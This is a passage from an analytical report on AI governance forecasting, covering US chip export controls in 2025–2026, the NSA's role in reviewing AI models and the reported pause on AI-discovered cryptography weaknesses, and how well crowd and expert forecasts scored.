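Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it, and the department promised a replacement.

The Trump administration objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Industry and foreign partners had made similar complaints. The administration also had a commercial reason to act quickly, because the rule would have capped chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The president was in Saudi Arabia that day, at the start of a Gulf tour on which American companies announced large sales of AI chips.

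The administration had stopped enforcing the rule without repealing it, which caused a year of confusion. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for delivery elsewhere. The January rule had rewritten the section containing that requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule, some people thought the old requirement was suspended too.

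On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that the requirement predated the January rule and still applied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said the requirement had remained fully in force. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said the 2025 announcement had created an opening, and that it was unclear how many chips had gone through it. Both accounts can be true, because a legal requirement gives little protection if exporters think nobody is enforcing it.

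### Selling the H20 and the H200 to China

Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay below the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China anyway. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

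The arrangement was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law bars BIS from charging for licence applications. It also showed that the government was willing to trade a security restriction for money, a motive missing from the 2018 forecasts.

Officials also had a strategic argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them addicted to American technology. Flynn made a more measured version of this argument in 2020. The strategy works only if China keeps buying. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and the government discouraged companies from ordering it. H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

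In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's performance score. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the rules on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China, but would now consider each application on its merits if the chip's performance score was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

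| Chip | Performance score | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence policy for China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Normally refused |

In 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to stay within the government's limit. This time the government seems to have set the limit to suit existing chips, since AMD's chip falls just below it and the rule names both that chip and the H200 as examples.

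Exporters had to meet several conditions:

- American customers must not face delays, and the exports must not use factory capacity needed to make chips for them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
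- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China. The day before the rule took effect, the president put a 25% tariff on these chips when they entered the country. The tariff let the government take a share of the sales without taxing exports or charging for licences.

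The rule lets China apply for a chip with more than three times the score of the A100, which BIS blocked in 2022. But the leading chips had also improved, so China's position relative to American buyers changed less than that comparison suggests.

### Chips that stay outside China

The earlier controls let Chinese companies rent chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this loophole (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). The administration acted through its own rule, which has been in force since 19 November 2026.

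According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model have a combined score of 32 million.

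Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several sites. The rule also applies when an operator buys chips for a permitted customer and later switches them to a Chinese customer. Operators of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they risk losing access to future chips.

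The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. It also restores the 2023 licence requirement for several dozen other countries, which suggests that abandoning the January 2025 rule had suspended some older controls along with the new ones.

It also formally removed most of the January 2025 rule, including the control on model weights. That control had been in the regulations for 22 months, but nobody had ever had to comply with it. The government may still have wanted to restrict models, since in June it had required licences for two Anthropic models without relying on a general control on weights.

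Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. BIS normally writes its own rules, so a forecaster who had studied only BIS would have missed the offices responsible for this one.

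### Did the controls only tighten?

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Worldwide licences for chips, first control on weights | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | January rule abandoned | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for a share of revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 licences considered case by case | Looser |
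| May 2026 | Licences confirmed for Chinese companies abroad | Tighter in practice |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access; control on weights deleted | Mostly tighter |

Morrison Foerster saw a clear long-term trend of expansion since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That describes the scope of the rules fairly well, since they now cover more countries, more kinds of customer and remotely rented computing power. It describes the treatment of chips less well, because China can now apply for hardware that BIS would have refused in 2024. A forecast that "controls will tighten" would therefore need to specify which controls. Such a forecast made in January 2025 would have looked wrong for most of the following year.

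Congress has been more consistent than the presidency. Senate Democrats pressed President Trump on chip controls when he met President Xi in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), but Republicans also applied pressure. In November, Scissors and Wong accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026).

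Lawmakers are now trying to restrict chip sales through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to it. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for those sales, so the ban would mainly stop a president from changing that policy, as one did with the H200.

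Since July, this effort has also included the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. China objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December.

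### China's own controls

China has used export controls on technology, minerals and, less openly, people. In 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to its list of restricted technologies, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. The October 2026 draft would add 23 AI technologies to that list.

Minerals gave China more leverage. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In December 2024, a day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts.

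In October 2025 China went much further, claiming authority over some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It also planned case-by-case reviews of exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. The measure's reach resembled that of the American foreign direct product rule.

This led to a bargain after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended its new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a September rule that had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary they owned at least half of. Hogarth and others had identified foreign chips as China's weak point but paid much less attention to what China could withhold in return. There is good reason to doubt that controls can only tighten, since each side can now respond to the other's restrictions with damaging ones of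 its own.

The evidence of restrictions on AI staff is weaker because it comes from press reports rather than published rules. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. If these reports are right, Beijing was restricting the movement of DeepSeek's researchers while the company published its weights and methods. The two policies are compatible because experienced staff know things that papers leave out, and a rival could hire them.

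### Two crowd questions

Unlike writers in 2018, forecasters had numerical questions about these policies, with deadlines, but the results are still hard to interpret.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* asked whether controls on advanced AI chips, cloud access or model weights would take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. Only controls that applied broadly, not to a single country or company, counted. The crowd's final forecast was 5%, and the answer was no. The Brier score for the yes-or-no event is (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025, which is excellent, but the last forecast before a question closes is usually the easiest to get right.

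Most of what happened did not count toward the question. The H20 restriction came in April, before the window opened, and affected one company's sales to one country. The January 2025 rule was the baseline, so it would not have counted even if companies had been required to comply in May. The September rule on subsidiaries covered exports in general and relied on a list of named companies. The rule on remote access would probably have met the criteria, but it came almost 11 months late.

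The question's criteria were also broader than its title, which covered only "new or expanded" controls. For model weights, the criteria counted an "expansion or modification" of the January control. The decision in May not to enforce that control was a modification in the ordinary sense of the word, but whoever resolved the question evidently followed the title.

The other question, from the public forecasting website Metaculus, was *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023). Its deadline was the end of 2025. One stored copy of the page shows a probability of 75%. On 29 October 2025, the probability was 18%, from 119 forecasters.

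It is unclear how Metaculus resolved this question, and the January rule could support either answer. The rule had legal force from 13 January 2025, which supports yes. But if "enact" means putting a control into practice, no is the better-supported answer, because the government dropped the rule before anyone had to comply.

The word "software" causes a separate problem because BIS described AI models as software programs but classified their weights under 4E091, where the "E" stands for technology. Software items have a "D" instead. On a strict reading, the United States could have controlled the weights of generative AI models without controlling any generative AI software. The question was still open nine months after the rule took legal effect, so the site's administrators apparently had not considered the rule enough for a yes.

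| Forecast | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 18% | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The choice of resolution therefore affects these scores far more than small differences in forecasting skill do. The forecasts were also sensitive to wording. Another question on the same page was whether the US would restrict the transfer of trained AI models before 2026, and 17 forecasters gave a 90% chance that it would deny them to at least some entities. Most readers would think that was nearly the same event as the one given 18%.

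Questions like these could be improved by asking separately whether the government will publish a rule, whether it will take legal effect, and whether companies will have to obey it. The control on weights was published and took legal effect, but companies did not have to obey it. Neither question covered the chance that controls would loosen, though American chip policy moved mainly in that direction from May 2025 to January 2026.

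## Intelligence agencies and unreleased models in 2026

No company had to comply with the American control on model weights, but in 2026 the government found less formal ways to influence what AI companies released. The NSA took a leading role in testing new models, and newspapers reported that it had asked laboratories to pause one line of research. These events come closest to what forecasters described in 2018. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources in press reports.

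### Hacking models for selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and some 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. The same month, OpenAI offered its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted specialists.

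Both companies presented these limits as their own decisions. In June, the Commerce Department used a legal power to require licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models.

The case for restricting access to Mythos Preview was stronger than it had been for GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI worried about misuse that nobody had yet seen, whereas Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws. Developers can also fix such flaws, so a head start of a few months gives defenders some benefit.

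The head start was short. By July the public could use a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, and by October anyone could download GLM-5.3, which turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, so GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with Mythos Preview.

### The NSA's part in testing models

The American government already had a civilian body for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI published some of its findings, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. Senator Budd's office cited that report in its *CAISI Letter*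 (2026).

By August the NSA had a key role in a new government programme of voluntary model testing. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), so outsiders could not tell which models it had seen.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

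VandeHei named no model, company or legal power, and it is unclear what "rejected" means in a voluntary programme. Officials may have advised against a release and the company may have agreed, perhaps because it feared the consequences of refusing. That fear would be understandable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The two Anthropic models that needed licences in June could be among those he meant.

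### From private warnings to a public one

If VandeHei's account is right, the cryptography case began that summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

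*The New York Times* later identified the encryption at risk as elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known of a weakness in it since at least October, and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November, as summarised in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026).

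In elliptic curve cryptography, a user picks a secret number k and publishes a point Q on a mathematical curve:

Q = k × P

P is a publicly known starting point. Computing Q from k takes a moment, but for a common size of curve, the best published method of recovering k from Q takes about 2^128 steps. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 11 trillion years. A hypothetical shortcut that needed 2^100 steps would be 268 million times faster but would still take that machine 40,000 years. A shortcut that needed 2^80 steps would take it two weeks. A mathematical weakness can therefore be real, and alarming to specialists, well before anyone can use it.

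On 3 December, *The New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The sources said the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. By the next day, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied. His sources may overlap with the newspaper's, so his account may not be independent confirmation.

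While these private discussions continued, Anthropic published other cryptographic research on 30 November. The papers concerned lattice cryptography, the basis of some new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's models had found a theoretical attack, and outside cryptographers could read the papers and judge that it was impractical.

On 2 December the NSA publicly told operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said in a release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and called these, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Post-quantum standards also help against the new attacks because they rely on different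 mathematics. The operators already faced a 1 January deadline under an existing NSA programme (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

The NSA also signed a second statement that day, with the White House cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. In that statement, listed in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) as "Recent Advances in Cryptographic and Cybersecurity Capabilities", the agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, though the NSA did little to explain this.

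Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call to upgrade. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common form of encryption. The next day the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, the version used in online finance (bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). British officials confirmed a new discovery but saw no immediate threat.

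The vagueness left investors to guess at the danger, and cryptocurrency prices plunged while cybersecurity shares soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The paper describes the statements that followed on Saturday 5 December as a coordinated effort by the companies and the administration to calm people down.

In that day's joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said they had reported the findings promptly to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They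 were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies kept the algorithm out of their statement, but *The New York Times* published its name two days later. The leak weakened the secrecy, because other researchers now knew where to look.

### The NSA's denial

The NSA responded to the reports on 8 December in a statement to Axios, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). It said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The agency said it was working with the laboratories against foreign intelligence services that were targeting "their models, research, and people", so that American companies could develop the technology "at full speed".

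*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presented this denial as a response to the reports of a pause, but the quoted words do not mention a pause, cryptography research or the review of unreleased models. An agency could ask two companies to stop work on one subject and still believe it was not slowing technology in general. The denial is a reason to doubt that the NSA is holding back AI as a whole, but much weaker evidence that it never made the narrower request.

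| Point | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness | Affects some encryption now in use | Affects elliptic curve cryptography; RSA-2048 is not broken |
| The pause | The NSA says it is not slowing advances in technology | The NSA asked for a pause and a small, supervised team |
| Publication | The companies consulted the government on what to disclose | The NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected |
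| Model reviews | The NSA has a key role in voluntary testing and wants access to all models | The administration rejected or pulled back several models |
| Theft | Foreign intelligence services are targeting the laboratories | Officials fear that China could steal the cryptography work |

The official statements establish that two leading laboratories withheld important results for security reasons after consulting the government, but not that the government asked them to stop research or blocked a model. The NSA's remarks about foreign spies make the reported motive more believable.

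### Compared with the 1970s

The NSA's dispute with university cryptographers in the late 1970s looks like an obvious precedent, but the parties came to it from opposite directions.

| | 1977–82 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First approach | An NSA employee warned the organisers of a symposium | The laboratories reported their progress to the NSA |
| Legal power | Arms export law, cited in a private letter; a patent secrecy order; then voluntary review | None cited in the reports of the pause |
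| What was withheld | One invention, until June 1978; perhaps parts of two papers | The methods and the exact dates of discovery; the algorithm, until unnamed sources identified it to the press |
| Subject | Mostly new codes | Weaknesses in codes already in use |

In the 1970s professors wanted to publish, and the NSA had reason to fear strong codes it could not read. In 2026 the companies were used to keeping secrets for commercial reasons and had little to gain from publishing a way to attack their own customers. The NSA was also urging people to adopt stronger codes. When the agency agreed to the voluntary system of 1980, it worried that one "blockbuster" paper would get past it. In 2026 the researchers themselves brought the agency something like that blockbuster.

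The fission censorship of 1940 is a closer match, because scientists also began that effort, officials joined later, and it relied on consent. But outsiders eventually learned what the physicists had withheld, and they could count the papers the NSA reviewed after 1980. Nobody outside the government and the companies can yet find out what has been withheld about the AI models of 2026 or count how many have been reviewed.

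The law is relevant even without legal orders. The export control exemption for published technology does not cover secret methods, so a laboratory might need a licence to share them with foreign staff if the methods are covered by the control list. By keeping their methods secret, the companies could therefore be giving officials a legal power that publication would have removed. There are no reports that officials have used this power in this case.

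### Should the research have paused?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published on 4 December. She welcomed closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. She thought careful handling was essential for discoveries that threatened systems in use, since people need time to understand them and respond. But she distinguished caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself.

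Goldwasser's main reason was that cryptographers trust a code because many capable people have tried to break it in public and failed. She also argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her on this point in their statement. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which *Fortune* disclosed with the article, but the argument about public testing is standard in her field.

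The NSA has not acknowledged a pause or publicly defended one, but there is a reasonable case for it, starting with how long the repair takes. The owner of a flawed program can often install a fix within days, but replacing the mathematics behind encryption means changing software and equipment across whole organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have money and skilled staff, had planned to finish replacing theirs several years from now and are rushing to do it by the first half of 2027. Most organisations will take longer, and every improvement to the attack in the meantime increases the danger to them.

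Information sent today is also at risk. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. Trouble follows if

s + m > b

where s is how many years the data must stay secret, m is how many years it takes to change the encryption, and b is how many years pass before an adversary can break the old kind. If a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and it needs two years to upgrade, the old encryption has to hold for twelve. Research that shortens b hurts that hospital even if it upgrades on schedule.

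VandeHei pointed out that the laboratories are responsible for their own security, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal their work and use it to break encryption. A small team gives spies fewer people to recruit and fewer computers to break into. Because very few companies have models this capable, a pause would also need agreement from far fewer parties than Szilard's scheme did in 1939.

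How long secrecy would delay attacks depends on how quickly others could find the same weaknesses. Open-weight models are only months behind the best released ones. The models that found these weaknesses were unreleased, which probably adds to the lead, but a rival who knows to examine elliptic curves could catch up somewhat faster. A delay of a year might protect organisations that upgrade quickly, but it would help those that take five years much less. Meanwhile, defenders would know less about how severe the weakness was.

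Goldwasser's position partly matches the NSA's reported request. She accepted secrecy about dangerous results, and the agency reportedly wanted a small team to continue the work. They differ over how many people should do it. Her argument is strongest for research on the new standards, where everyone can learn from public attacks whether the replacement is safe, and weaker for an attack on old encryption that everyone is already trying to abandon. A supervised team would still pose a problem because the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, could have its own uses for an unpublished attack. Its public push to replace the old encryption is some evidence against that motive, since an upgrade makes the attack less useful.

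### Scoring the secrecy forecast again

In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a major institution would withhold key work because of geopolitical concerns. The prediction was graded partly correct on the evidence from 2019, but it fits the events of 2026 much better.

| Part | MIRI and GPT-2, 2018–19 | Cryptography findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event: a major institution withholds key work | Partly right | Right |
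| Date: by 29 June 2019 | Right | Wrong by more than seven years |
| Cause: geopolitical concerns | Wrong | Probably right in part |
| Instrument: the institution's own choice | Right | Mostly right: company choice, after consulting officials |

The cause remains the most debatable part. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about giving defenders time and did not mention rivalry with China. The usual delay before disclosing a software flaw could also explain their silence, without any pressure from the NSA. The evidence for a geopolitical motive is the NSA's remarks about foreign spies and the anonymous reports about China. If a later account confirms the request to pause, the grade for cause should rise and the grade for instrument should fall.

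Hogarth's separate claim that certain key machine learning research would leave the public domain also looks more accurate than it did in 2025. His reason, fear of malicious actors, is close to the one the companies gave. But his claim was strictly about research on how to build AI, while the known secret of 2026 is a piece of mathematics that AI found. The withheld methods may include new ways of training or directing a model, but the companies have not said whether they do.

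This difference also limits the episode's value as evidence for the broader claim that military value would end the open publication of AI research. In October 2026, when Anthropic reportedly already knew about the elliptic curve weakness, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. Anthropic published its lattice papers only two days before the NSA's warning. Even within cryptography, the companies withheld the findings that threatened systems in use but published an attack that nobody could use. Security secrecy came about eight years after the forecasts, mostly through consultation and reported requests, and it covered particular results while the rest of the field kept publishing.

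## What the scored record says about forecasting AI governance

The 14 claims from 2015 to 2018 can't show how well people forecast AI policy in general, because they are few and most came from the same handful of writers. Two larger records help. The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions every year since 2019. Foretell, a platform CSET launched in 2020, collected probabilities from a crowd on questions with written rules.

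### Are governments harder to forecast than companies?

By its 2026 edition, the State of AI Report had graded 69 of its predictions, nearly all of them about the 12 months after they were made. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

In July 2026 it analysed the first 59 predictions by topic. Those about industry scored 75% with half credit, and those about geopolitics 38%. It concluded that, over a single year, its forecasts about AI and the companies building it had been more accurate than those about governments and dealmakers.

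The geopolitics figure rests on only four predictions, and two of those weren't about government action. One was that a Chinese laboratory would make a research breakthrough, and the other was that Chinese and European defence start-ups would raise over $100 million. The six predictions labelled "policy" scored 67%. The two topics together scored 55%, against 59% overall, and counting one partly correct prediction as fully correct would have closed the gap.

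Some predictions about governments are also filed under other topics. For example, the one about Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies is under hardware. It is more informative to pick out every prediction that depended on a government, regulator or international body, whatever its label. State of AI's full published list has about 12 such predictions.

| Year made | Prediction | Authors' grade |
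|---|---|---|
| 2018 | An OECD government blocks an AI takeover | Miss |
| 2018 | Asian chip companies become part of the trade war | Miss |
| 2020 | Nvidia does not complete its purchase of Arm | Hit |
| 2022 | A politician backs regulating AI laboratories like biosafety laboratories | Miss |
| 2023 | American or British regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes limited progress | Hit |
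| 2023 | A generative AI company is investigated over the US election | Partial |
| 2024 | A state's $10 billion investment in an American laboratory prompts a security review | Partial |
| 2024 | The EU applies its AI Act more softly than expected | Partial |
| 2025 | President Trump bans state AI laws and the Supreme Court overrules him | Partial |
| 2025 | An AI-driven attack leads to an emergency NATO or UN debate | Partial |
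| 2025 | "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | Miss |

These 12 predictions scored 46%, and the other 57 scored 60%. Two of the three hits among the 12 were predictions that something would not happen. The other ten, which needed a government to act, scored 35%. Industry predictions scored 65% when we likewise leave out one that self-driving cars would stay experimental.

The paper's conclusion therefore holds up in a narrower form. The forecasters had trouble predicting that a government would take a particular step within a year. But ten predictions are a small sample, and regrouping forecasts after they have been graded makes it easier to find a pattern.

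The forecasters also graded their own predictions, and some of the grades look generous. They counted as a hit a 2021 prediction that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy on a standard test, although their own note says the model "almost matched" it. They gave the election investigation a partial, noting "Not yet, but there's still time". They graded a prediction about buying a chip company against broader wording than the original. Lowering these three grades and the debatable hit for "goes dark" by one step each reduces the overall score from 57% to 54%. Self-grading has little effect on the total, but it could easily change the result for a topic with four predictions.

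The *State of AI Report* argues that 48% is better than it sounds because most of its predictions are of unlikely events. A Metaculus question from late 2020, *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), provides some evidence against that. The median answer from 31 people was four out of eight, so outsiders evidently thought that the average prediction on that year's list had about an even chance. The report later counted five as true.

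Forecasting the technology is hard too. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) studied 69 resolved questions about test scores, computing power, numbers of papers and economic indicators. About 70% of the crowd's final forecasts beat an even spread of probability over the possible answers, but the crowd's average score was well below the site's usual level. The forecasters underestimated progress on tests and overestimated the number of papers. Prieto thought that paper counts over six months could depend more on conference dates than on underlying growth, so the shortfall in papers may not be a sign of secrecy.

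### Foretell's three worlds

Foretell's organisers wanted to forecast the general state of technology and security in 2025, which no single question could cover. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) began with three scenarios.

| Scenario for 2025 | US–China tensions | AI industry | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | Rise | Booms | Deep divisions between the Pentagon and the AI industry |
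| Virtually Integrated | Fall | Booms | Remote workforces spread around the world |
| Domestic & Securitized | Rise | Declines | A less global economy; AI companies rely more on defence money |

They left out a world with falling tensions and a declining industry, because the experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

They broke each scenario into trends that would come before it, and chose statistics to represent each trend. For rising tensions they used trade, visas for Chinese citizens with exceptional abilities, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. The crowd forecast each statistic, and the organisers compared its forecast with a projection from past data:

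trend departure = gap between crowd forecast and projection ÷ width of the projection's 95% range

For 2021 the crowd forecast US–China trade of $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The range was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142 ÷ 156, or about 0.9. Dividing by the range keeps a statistic's normal volatility from looking like a surprise. The four departures for tensions were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, averaging about 0.6.

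The crowd expected tensions to rise faster than past data suggested, which counted against the Virtually Integrated scenario. Its forecasts barely distinguished between the other two scenarios. Commercial investment in AI research was the main sign that would separate a boom from a decline, and the crowd's forecast for it differed from what past data suggested by only 0.2.

The Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario came closest to what happened. By 2025 the United States had restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and private investors were putting large sums into AI. Trade in goods with China had fallen to $414.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations*. The scenario is less accurate about AI companies' relations with the Pentagon, which signed agreements with four leading companies in 2025 and fell out with one of them in 2026.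 The $100,000 visa fee fits the Domestic & Securitized scenario better, since falling skilled migration was one of that scenario's signs.

Trade was a poor year-by-year measure of tension. The crowd's mean forecast for U.S. trade with China in 2020 was $506 billion, and the actual figure was $560.1 billion, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2021). The projection from past data was about $622 billion, so the crowd correctly predicted that trade would fall below the trend but expected roughly twice the actual shortfall.

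Inflation then pushed up the dollar value of trade. ChinaFile noted that the value jumped even as the number of laptops the United States imported from China fell by 15%. Anyone who judged tensions by trade in 2022 might have thought they were easing, even though Washington imposed its main chip controls that year. Page and colleagues had recognised the general problem that what people can measure seldom matches exactly what they want to know.

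Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, chose the measures differently. He interviewed 17 people with a professional interest in relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and used their answers to pick 19 statistics and events. Ten of the 17 expected relations to improve over five years, five expected no change and two expected them to get worse. The crowd's forecasts were more often closer to the less optimistic group's, including on the value of big technology companies' defence contracts.

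Five years later, the optimists look mostly right about business. Brookings found that the potential value of Pentagon AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in a single year, though those figures cover all suppliers and include money the Pentagon may never spend. Breaking a large question into smaller ones helps only with the parts that somebody thinks of, and nobody's measures covered the dispute of 2026. Page's interviews produced six factors, such as Chinese military aggression and protests by technology workers, but none was a disagreement over the terms on which a willing company would sell.

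### A miss that disappeared

Foretell's crowd gave a mean forecast of $441 million for Pentagon spending on AI research contracts in the second half of 2020. An early count put the figure at $302.8 million, and the organisers called this the crowd's biggest miss up to then.

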